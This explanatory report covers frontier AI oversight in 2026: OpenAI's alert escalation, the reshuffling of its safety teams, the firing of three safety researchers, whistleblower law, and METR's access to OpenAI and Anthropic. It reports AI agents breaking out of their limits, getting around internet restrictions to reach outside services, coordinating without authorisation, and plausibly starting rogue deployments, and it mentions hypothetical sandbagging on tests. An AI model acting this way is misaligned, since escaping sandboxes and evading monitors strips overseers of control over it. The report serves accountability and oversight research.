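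OpenAI staff noticed agents breaking out of their limits, traced the activity to a particular evaluation and let the evaluation continue. This shows that a developer will not always deal with a danger once its staff have noticed it. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received that spring or how many tests they stopped. One bad call in 200 alerts would suggest a fairly good system that rarely fails, while one in three would be alarming. The case became public because an attack on another company led to an investigation. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard about the decision of 27 June.

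### Who receives alerts now, and who can stop a run

OpenAI announced several changes to its escalation process in August. Automated monitors that read models' reasoning and actions now alert both security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. This partly addresses the split between teams, because both groups learn of an event at the same time. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment.

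OpenAI now also expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Before this change, on 27 June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI was also still writing a protocol to define which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a protocol, the team that saw the message board in May would not have had to judge for itself whether it was important. The protocol is also meant to clarify who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. This suggests that these powers were unclear before, and OpenAI has not published which posts hold them now. It says that its remedies went through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety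 Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but does not say when either body first heard about the warnings.

The new arrangements were soon tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. This warning travelled much faster than those in May and June, when it took weeks for the right people to learn what was going on.

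Stopping the run took much longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether staff should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI classed the alert as severe, its staff missed the 30-minute limit by around two hours. The reviewer may have assumed that the software would stop the run, or may not have felt entitled to stop it alone.

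OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other work with tools on its most capable models, its second such pause in about two months. Staff reviewed earlier runs and found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route. The monitors had rated some of these cases as less severe than they were. According to Mediafax, some alerts had been misread because the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, so its attempt to get out looked like a failure even though its requests had left the test environment. This resembles what happened on 27 June.

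## Reorganised safety teams and dismissed researchers

A warning is passed on quickly only if it is somebody's job to receive it, and AI developers often create, move and cut such jobs. When a developer splits up a safety team, the members may keep working on safety but stop seeing one another's results. Dismissing a researcher can leave outsiders without the person who knew how to answer their questions. Most of the well-documented cases are from OpenAI.

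### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* found this alarming, because for a time Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

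Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. Outsiders learned of this from his LinkedIn page some weeks later. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the preparedness work across several teams. After the change, the group was probably the main place where OpenAI brought together results on different dangers.

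In February 2026, OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to fill the vacant post of head of Preparedness. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro moved to a narrower job on AI systems that improve themselves.

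OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

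Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of danger, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. Access to information depends less on what the group is called than on whether the three leaders regularly see one another's results and whether Jain has her own staff to combine them, neither of which OpenAI has disclosed.

The company had already closed other safety teams. It dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, in May 2024, and AGI Readiness that October. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that it closed a third, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. A company can also weaken a team by giving it too few resources. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained that it was "struggling for compute", as Transformer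 reported when he resigned.

### One central team or specialists in every team

A central team can notice a pattern that no single specialist would. Suppose a model deliberately does badly on tests, and specialists in cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement each get a slightly odd result of a kind that occurs by chance in 10% of normal models. Each specialist could reasonably ignore their own result. But if the results are independent, all three would occur together in only 0.1% of normal models, and only someone who sees all three will realise this.

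Critics of reorganisations also argue that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and influence over decisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). A named team is also easier to hold responsible afterwards, because people outside the company know who judged a model safe and can ask them why.

On the other hand, a central team may be too far from the engineers. The Next Web points out that it can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. A specialist who works alongside the engineers hears about a change in training before anyone writes it up, and can suggest a different design while it is still easy to change. Earlier interview studies found that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, which having specialists work alongside engineers might avoid.

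If a safety specialist's pay and promotion depend on a manager whose own success depends on launching the product, the specialist has a reason to play down bad results, and models of biased advice predict that the board will learn less. That reason is weaker for a specialist who sits with the engineers but answers to the head of safety. OpenAI's description of its three research leaders suggests this kind of arrangement.

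OpenAI made safety part of research in July 2026, when its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mia Glaese is vice president of both, so under the arrangement that the EU's Code of Practice treats as sufficient, someone else would have to monitor risk management.

The events of 2026 do not clearly favour either arrangement. The Preparedness team still existed in May and June, when different groups at OpenAI saw parts of the agents' misbehaviour and nobody combined what they had seen. The August warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability still came under the new arrangement, about a week after the reported break-up, although the same people may have done the work under new titles. A better test would compare how long a surprising result in one subject took to reach the leaders of the other subjects before and after July.

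### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

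A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what came before. Before either joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, people at several developers were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Greenblatt was also helping METR to analyse records of the breach.

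On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

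The researchers describe different explanations from OpenAI:

| | What OpenAI gave as the reason, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

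OpenAI says that an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She added that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself.

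OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke or whether it believes any of them was the source of the leak. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Neither side has published the Signal messages, and some may no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but they also leave him with less evidence to defend himself. thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI's explanation, accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish details about former staff.

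All three were prominent critics of the speed of AI development, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Even an impartial search for people who had private chats with a safety researcher would mostly find safety staff, and the most active of them would have the most chats. Korbak had also written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. The company had therefore tolerated open criticism for at least some time.

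The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. If security staff found disappearing messages on ten phones and the company dismissed only the three best-known critics, the rule would look like a pretext. Retaliation would be much less likely if the company also dismissed people who had never criticised it. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI had questioned others, but did not report what happened to them.

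In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and that he was really dismissed for complaining to the board about security. Outsiders could judge this case more easily because OpenAI had told him what he had supposedly done wrong, so they could debate whether it deserved dismissal.

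On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

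### What the evaluator lost

In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on 8 October, the three researchers worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the researchers objected that these agreements fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

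METR may still be worse off without Korbak, since it loses a technical contact who can do much more than pass on files. Such a contact can tell an evaluator that a log exists, that a column in it is misleading, or that a test stopped working in June. These answers matter most when the evaluator needs each one to decide what to ask next. In an assessment lasting 30 working days, a contact who answered twice a day would let the evaluator follow a lead through 60 rounds of questions. If each answer first needed a three-day legal review, the evaluator would get only ten rounds, though OpenAI could truthfully say in both cases that it had answered every question.

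A go-between like Korbak may also argue for the outside investigators. Before METR's investigation, Glaese wanted to make sure it would not expose OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable, and OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. The next person in Korbak's role may argue less hard for access, knowing what happened to Korbak.

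Other employees may also become more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and Wang worried staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported. Both have an interest in saying so, and the effect is hard to measure. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, so it still has someone who knows the Hugging Face records well, but he cannot tell it what OpenAI's staff are worried about now.

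The researchers' letter asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations. Publishing such rules would be an easy way to demonstrate that agreement. Without them, a careful employee will probably ask permission for everything, including conversations that the company would readily have allowed.

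### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic gave its staff a rule of this kind in October 2026, when it announced that METR employees would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. Staff should share information with METR except in certain categories that Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, such as the designs of its models. An employee can check a list like this before speaking. But the dispute over Astra was also about model design, and an Anthropic employee who wanted to warn METR that a new design made reasoning harder to read might not be allowed to explain why.

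Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach, and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Coxon explained the decision publicly, so the motive is clearer than for most departures, but the resignation does not show how Anthropic treats people who disagree and stay.

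Some safety staff leave one developer to join another. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026. These moves did not change the total number of people working on safety at the two companies, but each company lost someone who knew how its systems and committees worked.

Google and Meta have also reorganised their safety and responsibility teams, spreading their members across the company, Axios reported in 2024. Like OpenAI, both argued that the work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team. Current or former Google DeepMind employees were among the 13 people who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public about AI. These cases suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but the evidence lacks the detail that the *Journal* obtained about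 that company. xAI has had lighter legal duties, because California's AI whistleblower law requires more of developers with higher revenue.

### Why people leave

Outsiders can see when safety staff leave a developer but often have to guess why. In May 2024 Transformer listed eight people known for concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said they had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety. OpenAI had dismissed two of the eight, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Kokotajlo suspected that others had left for reasons similar to his, but Fortune (2024) noted that he could not speak for all of them.

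People also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. *Business Insider* counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including one who left to start something new and another who moved to a part-time advisory role after being diagnosed with a chronic illness. A safety team of 60 people with an ordinary annual turnover of 15% would lose nine people a year. A count of departures is therefore informative only when compared with the departure rate for other researchers at the same company, which developers do not publish.

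The count also misses people who lose influence without leaving. Mądry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI when they stopped running Preparedness. Candela said he wanted to get back to hands-on work, which may be the whole explanation, but a manager whom executives had pushed aside might give the same reason.

Some people who leave may not be free to explain why. In 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage. To outsiders, former colleagues who signed would have seemed to have no complaints.

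### Protection for staff who speak up

Companies' own rules give employees some protection. Anthropic, for example, restricts the use of non-disparagement agreements to discourage employees from raising safety concerns. But a company can change its rules, and it usually judges for itself whether it has followed them. Legal protection does not depend on the employer's goodwill, but it covers fewer kinds of warning.

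California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) contains the most specific whistleblower protections now in force in the United States. The text published by FindLaw forbids a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate.

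Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in the report. This gives directors a legal right to hear about such concerns, which a company's own promise to brief its board does not.

The law makes it easier to prove retaliation. Suppose an engineer reports a qualifying danger to her manager, and the developer dismisses her a month later, citing her use of an unapproved messaging app. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Records of how it treated other people who used the app would probably decide the case.

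The protections have several gaps, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out:

- Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This could mean a small safety team or a large part of the staff, and a court may have to decide. Other employees have protection only when they report a breach of the law.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expects 49 deaths does not qualify.
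- Only some dangers count. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own is included, but one that a person directs is not, however large it is.
- Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators have no protection, although developers often use contractors to test models.

Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments weakened the safeguards. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

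LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough for the law to apply, and that only OpenAI also had enough revenue to count as a large developer. On that reading, the ban on retaliation covered xAI's staff, but xAI did not have to give them an anonymous channel. Other companies may have crossed either threshold since.

OpenAI's dismissals show how narrow the list of recipients is. SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells METR about a danger, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Korbak's complaints to his managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models might qualify, if he had reasonable cause to think this created a catastrophic risk. In another disputed case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch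 and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The law would probably help her less than Korbak, because harm to individual children, however serious, is not among the catastrophic risks it defines.

The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects the whistleblower's relatives, which matters in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies. But the protection covers only reports of breaches, and a new danger may not break any rule.

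The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report danger to the public only if they work for the government. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger, without requiring that it threaten a minimum number of deaths. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by mid-November.

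## What outside evaluators are shown and who controls their reports

Outside evaluators depend on developers for nearly everything they inspect. A developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides which models and records the evaluator may see, and can remove confidential details from the findings before publication. These terms are evidence of how much a developer is willing to let outsiders know. The fullest record of these terms comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose reports describe what each developer let it see.

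### How limited access leads to wrong conclusions

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a scale with three access levels. The scale accounts for what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
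|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": evaluators can question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": they also see some of its internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | Models with much greater abilities than the last |
| AL3 | "White-box": they can examine all its internal computations and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

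The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match in that order to the three levels of access, so "best practice" is the lowest level. The time allowed also varies a lot. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days.

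Weak access can produce false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, evaluators who can make only ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing no success, compared with 0.6% if they can make 100. If they can test only a version whose safeguards block four attempts in five, the success rate they see falls to 1%, and they have a 37% chance of seeing no success even in 100 attempts. Testing a version without safeguards avoids this drop, and reading the model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it.

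It can also produce false positives, in which evaluators overestimate the danger. Suppose a harmless model takes 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the evaluators have time to repeat any alarming test and count only results that recur, that chance drops to 5%. Repetition does not help if the test is faulty, because it will probably produce the same wrong result twice. Evaluators then need information from the developer, such as how its own staff ran a similar test.

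Deeper access creates risks for developers. Evaluators could leak secrets, work out a model's size from its output probabilities, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison.

METR also restricts information among its own staff. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers, but it could cause structural secrecy inside METR. For example, two researchers might notice the same odd behaviour in models from different companies and never tell each other.

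### Three inspections in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot inspection of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that focused on the AI agents they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

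The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some earlier agreements had given developers that right. Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note. Its statement that they redacted nothing else of importance therefore depends on its own judgement of what was important.

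Each company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Suppose an evaluator inspects ten developers and finds serious problems at four. If three of those four leave, readers will learn of serious problems at one developer in seven, or 14%, when the true share is 40%. Nothing public suggests that a company left METR's pilot, but outsiders might not know if one had.

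The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was much narrower. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed scope was seven questions about what the agents had done, and OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training, so they could not judge how staff had dealt with earlier warnings.

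The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. If they had split the transcripts and read for ten hours a day, their six days would have allowed about eight minutes for each. Many were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back to clear up questions about the data and to give them more complete data. They used the extra time to correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

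METR inspected Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published its report on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, or about 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI. The report refers to four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames for them internally.

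| | Four-company pilot | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from agents in internal use | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach | Whether AI is speeding up research |
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Material seen | Internal models with raw reasoning, and non-public information on their use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents | Data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
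| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | None, but about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| What the developer could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information |
| What METR could disclose about redactions | Whether they mattered to its conclusions | Whether they mattered, in wording agreed with OpenAI where possible | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

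METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But METR uses the free access it gets from developers for its other research too, so a developer that cut off access could harm that research as well as its own assessment.

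At OpenAI, the scope of METR's review probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. METR's private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30. METR paraphrased some of the others, so readers still learned roughly what they contained. But METR could not describe evidence it had never seen about how OpenAI handled the incident. METR also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and could not confirm its contents.

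### What Anthropic redacted

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

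uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of part of the report, includes METR's warning about the redactions. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Its staff disagreed among themselves, and their view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as they received more detailed information.

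Readers can still examine some published figures. On Anthropic's main index of test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. A reader who finds 1.4 more convincing cannot tell whether the redacted evidence should change their mind.

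Six weeks earlier Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, had argued against reports of this kind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Other developers could then copy safety measures that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the OpenAI report about as well as its writers could. METR said its Anthropic report did not meet this standard. METR had far more time and data at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but outsiders can check less of the reasoning in the Anthropic report.

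Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

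A committee of British MPs then asked about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and was still assessing the trade-off (White, 2026).

The argument about helping competitors is plausible, since a company that learned which methods had worked could copy them. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep that information secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's interpretation without publishing any secrets.

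The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report omitted important details that were in the private version. It said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at double the normal rate of progress.

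A report with no redactions can also leave out a lot of evidence. METR had no redactions to comment on when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have left this evidence out.

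METR has been able to publish embarrassing criticism of a developer it worked with. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models justified on balance. But in its first review of the February section, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

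### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Anthropic chose to share the August report for outside review. Its policy also sets out a formal procedure for outside review, which is required only in some cases. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers and needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them.

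The reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may redact their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because information is sensitive. It can divide the report among several reviewers, so one might see only the chapter on biological weapons. Reviewers may criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct, but may not disclose confidential facts such as a model's design, size or cost. They must also say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any are relevant to their disagreements with the company.

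Under this timetable, the review comes after the decision. Suppose a Risk Report covers the models in use on 1 January and reaches the board on 31 January. The reviewers could receive it on 7 February and comment on 9 March, when the models would have been in use for at least 67 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would already have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

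The review becomes compulsory when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra read METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

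On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to delay development only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

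At this threshold, the policy does require Anthropic to carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development work, and test systematically how its models behave. It must also publish Risk Reports on this work, subject to review by at least one outside expert. McCandlish had promised a few days earlier that the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress and describe new safety and security steps.

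The wording leaves it unclear whether outside review of Anthropic's next report is compulsory. The rule applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its statement on future models and a general trend, so it could conceivably argue that no model in the next report qualifies. That report is due by February 2027. If it is significantly redacted and has had no outside review, that would suggest Anthropic had taken the narrow reading.

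### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, before METR had finished its assessment, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the information and report their conclusions.

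According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

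Most of Anthropic's evaluators will have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, which differ from the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and METR is the only one in the third tier. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

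Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that evaluators disclose the limits of their access.

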